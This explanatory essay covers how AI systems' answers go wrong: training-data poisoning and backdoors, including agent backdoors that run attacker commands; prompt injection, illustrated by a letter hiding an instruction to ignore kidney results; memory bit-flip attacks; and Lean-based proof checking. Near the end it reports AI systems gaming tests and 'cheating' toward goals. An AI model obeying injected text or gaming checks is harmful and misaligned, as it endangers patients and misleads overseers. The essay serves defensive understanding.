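"Garbage in, garbage out" is not strictly true, because a model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In the MedCalc-Bench experiment, the original labels were right on only 10 (20%) of the 50 cases that doctors had worked out. The copy of Qwen trained on labels of that kind got 38.4% of those cases right, up from 28% before training. Some of the rise may come from learning the required format, but wrong labels can't explain the right answers.

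A likely explanation is that most of the original labels elsewhere were correct. Suppose the training data include 101 similar patients, each with a yes-or-no label that has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The more common label is wrong only if at least 51 of the 101 are, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.3^{k}\, 0.7^{101-k} < 0.0001$$

Training pushes a model towards the most common answer for similar inputs, so scattered labeling mistakes tend to cancel out. Northcutt and colleagues cite several earlier studies that describe deep learning as naturally robust to wrong labels.

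The calculation fails if the mistakes are systematic. If every label for patients with kidney failure is wrong, adding more of these patients won't help, even if they make up only 2% of the data and the overall error rate is low. The errors Northcutt and colleagues found were mostly systematic. People confuse tigers with cheetahs, for example, but not with CD players. Larger models reproduced these patterns more than smaller ones, so on mislabelled images they could score better against the wrong labels and worse against the corrected ones. Correcting the labels didn't change the models' overall ranking, but Northcutt and colleagues calculated that it would have if the share of wrong labels had been modestly higher.

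It is also possible to find many errors without knowing the right answers in advance. Land and Bikel compared the answers of 114 models using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(s - b)\big)$$

This is the chance that a model with ability $s$ gives the answer in the key. The question's difficulty is $b$, $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, $c$ allows for lucky guesses, $d$ is the limit for very strong models, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The formula is fitted to each question twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. If the key is right, stronger models should match it more often, so $d = 1$ should fit better. A better fit with $d = 0$ means that stronger models match the key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious answers in the key, 95% were judged wrong,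 but the judge was another AI model, GPT-5.4, which combined several models' opinions.

Ye and colleagues produced the recomputed labels by running five copies of one Gemini model and generally requiring four to agree. The copies could all misread a scoring rule in the same way, and the researchers acknowledge that a vote wouldn't catch this. Doctors gave a more independent check on the 50 MedCalc-Bench cases. The recomputed labels agreed with the doctors 74% of the time, compared with 20% for the original labels.

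Cleaning the training data doesn't always help much. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Repairing errors in the training data raised accuracy on a cleaned test set from 69.19% to 69.76%. The errors may have done the model little harm, or the audit may have missed most of them. In the test data, the pairs it flagged contained errors only about 1.7 times as often as randomly chosen pairs.

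Good input can also produce bad output. Kalai and colleagues' result on hallucination applies even if the training text contains no errors. In Guan and colleagues' tests on evolving medical guidelines, search tools changed models' accuracy by −3.15% to +14.14%, so access to current sources sometimes made the answers worse.

Some of the wrong labels in MedCalc-Bench came from good patient notes. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, which gave an albumin level no living patient could have. In another, the program that calculated a coma score counted one value twice. This second mistake is the kind Mellin had in mind in 1957, when the "garbage" was an error in the program.

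## Which attacks make a model's answers wrong, and which of them does encryption stop?

Scattered mistakes in training data tend to cancel out, but an attacker can plant mistakes that all push the model toward the same wrong answer. If a hospital's model then suggests 50 mg when the right dose is 5 mg, a security failure caused the error, which raises the question of whether a security tool would have prevented it.

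Encryption, enclaves and attestation stop unauthorised people from reading or changing what they protect, but only once the protection begins. An attacker can get round them by acting before then, or by using a route that the system has to leave open. Most known attacks that make a model's answers wrong work in one of these two ways.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Developers train language models on text from millions of websites, many of which anyone can edit. Someone who poisons that text reaches the training set through a route that developers leave open on purpose.

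Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of writing for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times. The documents taught a model to write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Engineers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

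With 100 documents the attack failed, and with 250 it worked at every size. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeable garbling, and 250 documents produced a rise of more than 200. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so the poisoned share of the largest model's training text was only

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

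Poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, more than 20 times the share for the largest model, and the attack worked about equally well on both. A bigger training set therefore doesn't dilute the poison the way people had assumed, and it gives an attacker more places to plant text.

But gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included post-training. They trained three small Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on its user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent could issue a command that let the attacker run any program on that computer. The largest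 model, with 4 billion weights, issued such a command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

The trigger in those tests was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's own request, so the attacker didn't have to send anything once the agent was in use. A rare string of characters hidden in material the agent reads worked on only 10.5% of requests with the largest model.

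A 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, the rare-string backdoor survived post-training but fired on only 1.4% of requests. So 250 documents shouldn't be taken as enough for every backdoor. Making a model take a specific harmful action seems to require far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish, at least in models this small. It is unclear whether larger models would need as many, because success rose with model size in every configuration they tried. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far its training has progressed.

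Planting the text looks feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tracks planted content from ordinary web pages through crawling and filtering, and Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such content can get into realistic training collections. Earlier work concentrated on sources like Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection, according to the paper.

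Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they almost never issued the malicious command without the trigger.

### False medicine that benchmarks miss

An attacker who wants wrong doses doesn't need a trigger. The model can simply learn a false fact and repeat it to everyone.

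Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this attack in a 2025 Nature Medicine study. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system whose researchers led the work, they added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medically harmful output, and standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

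*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for models that attackers poison during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on three medical question sets, including MedQA. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, an earlier version of the same study, models recommended harmful drug combinations more often as the share of poisoned examples grew.

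Poisoning can make a model wrong about one topic while barely changing its benchmark score. Suppose an attacker poisons everything the model learns about one drug, and a benchmark of 1,000 questions has two about that drug. Getting both wrong lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the roughly 1.2 points it varies by chance. The wrong answers could still harm a patient who takes the drug.

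Encryption wouldn't have stopped any of this, because the false text reached the model before its weights were finished and could be protected. The hospital's approved list contains the hash of the poisoned weights, so the enclave would sign every poisoned answer.

Integrity checks are more useful for private fine-tuning data. If a hospital reviews 5,000 example cases and stores their hash, it can detect any later change to the file. It can't use the hash to detect a bad example that a contractor slipped in before the review, and a small number of these may be enough for an attack to succeed. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

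Alber's team proposes checking the output instead. Their software compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships, and in a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. This is a useful safeguard, but the figure doesn't show how often the software flags correct statements by mistake.

### Backdoors that no test can find

So far the attacker has been an outsider. The company that trains the model could do the same thing, with much more control.

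*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

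In their definition, an honest training procedure returns a model $h$ that answers $+1$ or $-1$. The dishonest one returns a model $\tilde h$ and a key $k$. For any input $x$, the key lets its holder compute a nearly identical input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$x' = \text{Activate}(x, k), \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. The strength of this property depends on what the tester can see.

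Any model can hide such a backdoor from testers who can only send inputs and read answers. The proof uses digital signatures, which hardware also uses for attestation. The altered model behaves normally unless the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, so finding even one input on which it misbehaves is as hard as forging a signature. A hospital could test a million patient notes without detecting the backdoor. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist, an assumption most of the internet already depends on.

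A tester who can read the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues built a second kind of backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the full model and its training data. They proved this only for two simple types of network, and under stronger assumptions. One proof assumes that a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard to solve, which most cryptographers find plausible. The other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data.

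To plant this second backdoor, the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program starts from. This is a problem for the proposal to have an enclave certify a model's training, because a certificate with the hashes of the data and the program would be accurate even though the model had a backdoor.

The fix is to control the random numbers too. The customer could supply them, or several independent servers could generate them together. An enclave that ran the agreed program with those numbers would prevent this attack, so attestation can do more against it than against poisoned web text. But this defence works only if the supplier just rents out computing power. A hospital usually pays for the supplier's expertise as well, so the supplier picks the data and the program, and the hospital has no agreed version to compare them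 with.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the models people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof for visible weights covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A trained language model has many layers, and nobody can specify the distribution its weights should follow. A later construction covers language models but relies on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

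Two 2026 papers have narrowed the gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to already-trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee in deep networks, under which even a tester with unlimited computing power couldn't tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

### Why poisoned data can't hide a secret this well

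An outsider who can only poison data is in a weaker position than the company that trains the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for the common case where the attacker's secret reaches the model only through the responses attached to the poisoned examples.

Let $V(x)$ be the attacker's secret rule, which is 1 if $x$ should set off the backdoor and 0 if not, and let $S$ be a set of examples labelled by that rule. Training on $S$ produces a model whose backdoor fires when $V(x) = 1$. Write $B$ for a check of whether the backdoor fires. Then

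$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S),\, x\big)$$

is a copy of $V$ that the training procedure worked out from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and get a copy too. And if $V$ is so complicated that nobody could learn it from examples, training can't install it either. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and was also impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

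This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, where the secret enters through the random numbers rather than the examples. It's also less reassuring than it first appears, because the defender needs about as many labelled triggers as the attacker used, and a hospital that doesn't know it has a backdoor has none. Kaneko says explicitly that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

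### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It might be possible to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

Their method works when the right answer to one question follows from the answers to others. Take a drug whose dose is 0.5 mg per kilogram, so that $f(w) = 0.5w$ for a patient of weight $w$. For any $u$,

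$$f(10) = f(10 + u) - f(u)$$

Suppose an attacker has made a model answer 50 mg for a 10 kg child. Instead of asking about 10 kg, the hospital picks $u = 27$ at random, asks for the doses at 37 kg and 27 kg, gets 18.5 mg and 13.5 mg, and subtracts to get 5 mg. The attacker controlled the answer for 10 kg but couldn't know which weights the hospital would ask about. If the model is wrong on 15% of random questions, both answers are right at least 70% of the time, so the hospital can repeat this with new values of $u$ and take the most common result.

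The real method chooses the questions more carefully, but the idea is the same. It needs no access to the weights, so customers of closed models could use it. Its only assumption about the model is its average accuracy, which the customer can test.

The proofs' assumptions all concern the true answers, which must lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules such as small decision trees. A real dose may depend on kidney function, other medicines and a paragraph of free text, and no one has shown that it has the required structure. A hospital that knew a dose followed a simple formula might not need a model to calculate it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

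An older and more general defence is to add a little random noise to the input and see whether the answer changes. This can fail against a deliberate backdoor, because the attacker can corrupt all the nearby inputs as well.

### Hostile text in an ordinary letter

Suppose an outside clinic sends the hospital a referral letter containing text that a model can read but a person can't see. The text is an instruction to disregard the patient's kidney results. The model follows it and recommends 50 mg.

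This is prompt injection. The letter came through the channel the hospital set up for letters, and the enclave, weights and code are all intact. The attacker got the model to follow instructions in material it should only have read.

People often compare the problem to SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Attackers typed SQL into a form on a web page, and poorly written websites passed it to the database as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the website's command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

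David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), argues that the comparison is dangerous because language models have no equivalent fix. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts each token from everything that came before it:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \pi,\, q,\, d)$$

Here $\pi$ is the operator's instructions, $q$ is the doctor's question and $d$ is the letter. The model receives all three as one list of tokens. Developers can train the model to give more weight to $\pi$, or mark where $d$ begins and ends. Both make the attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it may never be possible to rule the attack out completely.

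David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has authority that outsiders can trick it into using for them. The advice is therefore to limit the damage, for example by giving a model no more privileges than an outsider has when it reads something from that outsider.

That is good advice for an agent that can send emails or move money. It helps the hospital less, because a model with no tools can still display "50 mg".

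Enclaves and encryption don't help with the letter either. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes the same limit for its own agent, which runs in an isolated virtual machine but still has to read untrusted web pages and emails there. Google therefore adds separate layers that scan incoming text, restrict outgoing links and check the agent's actions. Requiring clinics to sign their letters would reduce the number of possible attackers, but a clinic can unknowingly sign and forward a malicious document that a patient brought in. A signed record of each input could at least show afterwards which letter the model had read.

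David C also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, which an enclave makes harder.

### How often prompt injection works

Models have become much harder to fool with prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures Anthropic published in July from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for Fable 5.

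| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |

On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, though the test came from an outside firm. All six models are older than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls that model's resistance to prompt injection "world class" but doesn't give a rate.

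In a separate test of agents that use a web browser, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. The Decoder notes that this test used two extra layers of software, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. Zero out of 129 is a good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate with both layers on could still be as high as about 2.3%. It could be higher still because real attackers adapt to the defences they meet.

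Whether an attack succeeds depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. According to VentureBeat's summary of results Anthropic published in February for the older Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. OpenAI found a similar pattern with GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content, a category that includes the hospital's letter, worked more often.

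A hospital that sees a single attack success rate for a model should ask how many tries the attacker had, where the hostile text came from, and whether anyone would have noticed the attack. Gray Swan ran a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without its user finding out. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model.

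### Weights altered in storage or in memory

Protecting the system helps most when the attacker has to change the weights themselves.

An intruder who can write to a model's weights can make some of its answers wrong by changing a small fraction of those weights. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to plant false medical facts while its performance on other medical tasks held up. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false facts. A medical benchmark would probably miss the change, but a hash check would catch it if the hospital's approved hash dates from before the edit and nobody has forged the attestation. The altered model would then never receive the hospital's patient notes.

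That check normally happens when the model starts, but an attacker can also alter the weights later. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, and the bits are arranged in rows. If a program reads certain rows fast enough, charge leaks from a neighboring row and some of its bits flip. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to touch, which breaks the isolation between programs that share a chip.

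Flipping one bit can greatly change a weight. A common 16-bit format stores each weight partly as an exponent, and flipping the highest exponent bit of a small weight multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA's GPUs. The bit flips it caused reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. But flips were rare, about 16 per gigabyte of memory on the card tested, so NVIDIA could reasonably recommend error-correcting memory (ECC). ECC stores a few extra bits with each small block of data. It can repair one flipped bit per block and detect two, but three can cause it to correct the block wrongly.

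A year later, that defence looks weaker. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered memory much harder and caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off. They found 387 blocks with two flipped bits, which ECC can't repair, and two blocks with three, which it can't reliably detect.

For the hospital, the double flips mostly affect availability. When ECC detects an error it can't repair, the GPU stops all its programs and needs a reset, which is easier to notice than a wrong dose. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues crashed one card about once an hour, and they estimate that the most vulnerable card would crash every 20 minutes. Recovery in the cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker might keep that card out of service about half the time.

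However, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after it detects an error, and programs can use the corrupted data in the meantime. Lin and colleagues showed that an ordinary program could use that delay and the rarer triple flips to gain full control of a machine even with ECC on. An attacker with that much control could presumably change the weights at will. The paper demonstrates the takeover and the crashes, but not wrong answers from a model.

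Several other protections would help, though none is complete. Encrypting the GPU's memory, as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do, stops an attacker from choosing what a weight becomes, because encrypted data with a flipped bit generally decrypts to nonsense. Nonsense weights can still produce wrong answers, so the chip would also need to check that the data haven't changed. A start-up attestation would miss the flip, but the hospital's provider could hash the weights again every hour to limit how long a flip goes unnoticed. A cryptographic proof for each answer goes further because it ties the answer to the original weights.

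The simplest protection is not to share a GPU with strangers. Lin and colleagues consider attacks from another customer on the same card and from a malicious program on the hospital's own machine. A dedicated card prevents only the first. The paper's results come from cards with GDDR6 memory. The large data-centre chips that offer confidential computing mostly use a different type, so these flip rates may not apply to them.

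| Attack | Boundary crossed | Would encryption, an enclave or attestation stop it? | Protection that helps | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | From the public web into the training set | No, attestation signs the poisoned model | Filtering and tracing training text; checking answers against medical databases | A few hundred documents can be enough for a simple behaviour, and benchmarks may not show it |
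| Poisoned fine-tuning data | From a contributor or intruder into a private data set | Only changes made after someone has reviewed the data | A hash of the reviewed data; careful choice of contributors | Bad examples that the review misses |
| Backdoor planted by the developer | The customer's reliance on the developer | Only if the customer also controls the data, training program and random numbers | Self-correction, where the right answers follow a simple rule | Testing may never find it |
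| Prompt injection | Between material to read and instructions to follow | No, the text arrives through an authorised channel | Fewer privileges; scanning inputs; checking answers | In July 2026 tests, 2–20% success within 15 attempts |
| Weights edited in storage | Permission to write to the weights | Yes, if the approved hash is older than the edit | Hash checks before loading | An intruder who can also change the approved list |
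| Bits flipped in memory | Isolation between programs on one GPU | Partly, since a start-up check comes too early | A dedicated GPU; ECC; repeated hashing; proofs for each answer | Crashes, multi-bit errors, and flips between checks |

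## How can an answer be checked without trusting the system that produced it?

Even a perfectly protected system can give wrong answers. People can also sometimes know that an answer is right without trusting the system at all. For example, a pharmacist can work out a dose by hand and find that it matches the system's answer.

How sure someone can be of an answer depends on how they check it. The strongest checks are in mathematics. A zero-knowledge proof proves only that a model ran, not that its answer is true.

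### A proof from an undisclosed model

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has to supply a whole number that doubles to the sum. Given $a = 2k$ and $b = 2m$, the proof supplies $k + m$ and the steps showing that $a + b = 2(k + m)$. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem by one of a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

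People and AI systems write Lean proofs with shortcuts, which a part of Lean much larger than its kernel expands into full steps. Mistakes in that part do little harm, because the kernel checks the expanded proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who needs to know only whether the accounts add up, not how the company drew them up.

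On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges someone must walk along to get between its two most distant corners by the shortest route. For a cube, which has 6 faces in 3 dimensions, it is 3. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%, so mathematicians turned to a weaker claim. In the notation of the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, it says that for some polynomial $p$,

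$$\Delta(d, n) \leq p(d, n)$$

where $\Delta(d,n)$ is the largest diameter of any polytope with $d$ dimensions and $n$ faces. OpenAI's model proved that no such polynomial exists.

Nobody could confirm the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by looking at an example. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts passes on an AI's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. Huiberts had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. That is reasonable, even though readers know almost nothing about how the proof was produced. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not named the model or said what it asked the model to do, how much computing time it took or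 how much its researchers steered it. By contrast, a hospital that knew so little about a dosing model would have no reason to believe its answers.

Proofs without a certificate have been less reliable. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, and that he told Scientific American the concern is the rest.

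### What a Lean proof still depends on

The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences. Lean accepted it only because it exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to their account, excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

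The usual protection is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. One such kernel, nanoda, did not have this Lean bug. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a single malicious proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated. Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsense proof that Lean marked as checked because of a fault in a function for cutting up text.

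Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI has become very good at finding such bugs, but that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to. There are now 36 checkers for Lean proofs, including con-leche, which Breitner built and which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without errors and that the checkers nanoda and con-leche both accepted the full proof. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof.

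Someone who checks a proof also depends on their own computer. Building a Lean project can run arbitrary code, so a malicious proof could take over the machine used to check it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, which builds the proof inside a sandbox and checks an exported copy outside. Comparator's entry on Reservoir, Lean's package index, notes that the sandbox relies in turn on the operating system and hardware. The person checking the proof still needs a secure computer, but they can choose which one to secure, and other people can repeat the check on different machines.

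### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement is what anybody meant. This difference is the specification gap. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates it with a theorem about functions that reach a maximum, and patients' weights work just as well. Let $w(x)$ be the weight of patient $x$, and compare

$$\exists x\; \forall y:\; w(y) \leq w(x) \qquad\qquad \forall y\; \exists x:\; w(y) \leq w(x)$$

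The left-hand statement means that the ward has a heaviest patient. The right-hand one means that for every patient there is someone at least as heavy, which is trivially true because each patient is as heavy as themselves. Lean would accept a proof of the second and would not warn an author who had meant the first. The first is also false for an empty ward, an exception that people rarely mention but that a formal statement has to include.

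In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 points of the 29.5-point difference. Newer models seem to make far fewer errors. Of 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that a judge rejected, a further review found real errors in only four. AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, also carried out that review, so its figure is less reliable than the human-reviewed one.

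The best protection is for someone else to write the formal statement beforehand. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements that Google DeepMind and its collaborators keep for this purpose. Contributors have corrected 291 that didn't match the intended mathematics. AI provers regularly try to prove or disprove every statement in the collection, and when they succeed, it is usually because the statement was badly written.

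Even a machine-checked proof may not show what its presenter claims. In February 2026, a Lean forum user presented a "zero trust" machine-checked solution to an open problem. A reply (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026) pointed out that the proved statement was a trivial bound already in the literature, and that the problem collection had wrongly labelled it as open.

Still, a person can check a few statements much faster than a whole proof. For one release of AI-written results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

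A certificate also doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a wrong argument that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The argument relied on the incorrect factorization $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct one, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted the proof even though the original argument was still wrong.

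They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean code proves weaker versions of some estimates in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system for checking students' proofs, experts judged that 22 of 117 wrong steps were handled unfaithfully, compared with only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Translation is therefore least reliable on the steps that a checker most needs to catch. Likewise, a formally checked dose would give a hospital no assurance about the paragraph of reasoning beneath it.

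### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

Some answers don't need a proof language, because anyone can check them with arithmetic. The Jacobian conjecture was about functions built from polynomials. It held that if such a function has a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant (roughly, if it scales all small volumes by the same factor), then it never sends two inputs to the same output. In July 2026, Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* gives it in full:

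$$F_1 = (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$

$$F_2 = y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$

$$F_3 = 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the formula's Jacobian determinant is always −2, which algebra software can confirm almost instantly. A reader can then check on paper that the formula gives $(0, 2, 0)$ for both $(1, -1, 5)$ and $(0, 2, -16)$. Together, these results disprove the conjecture, and they would do so even if the formula had come from a stolen model on a hacked server.

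Few practical questions are like this. A hospital can easily check that a staff timetable never puts a nurse in two places at once, but it can't easily check whether a better timetable exists. No short calculation can settle a claim such as "this dose is safe".

### Tests and specifications for code

Programmers usually check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right ones. Suppose a program should give 0.5 mg of a drug per kilogram, up to a maximum of 30 mg. The programmer tests it with weights of 10, 20 and 40 kg and gets 5, 10 and 20 mg. A version that leaves out the maximum would pass all three tests but give a 100 kg patient 50 mg instead of 30 mg.

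Weak tests are a bigger problem when an AI system can see them, because it can keep changing the code until they pass. The mathematician Terence Tao, in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, says of AI systems that "if you give them a goal, they will cheat like crazy". The problem can also happen without cheating. In *Beyond Compilation*, many more of an agent's translations compiled when it could see Lean's error messages, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the test of whether they kept the textbook's meaning.

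A formal specification covers every input at once. For the drug program it could be

$$f(w) = \min(0.5\,w,\; 30) \quad \text{for every weight } w > 0$$

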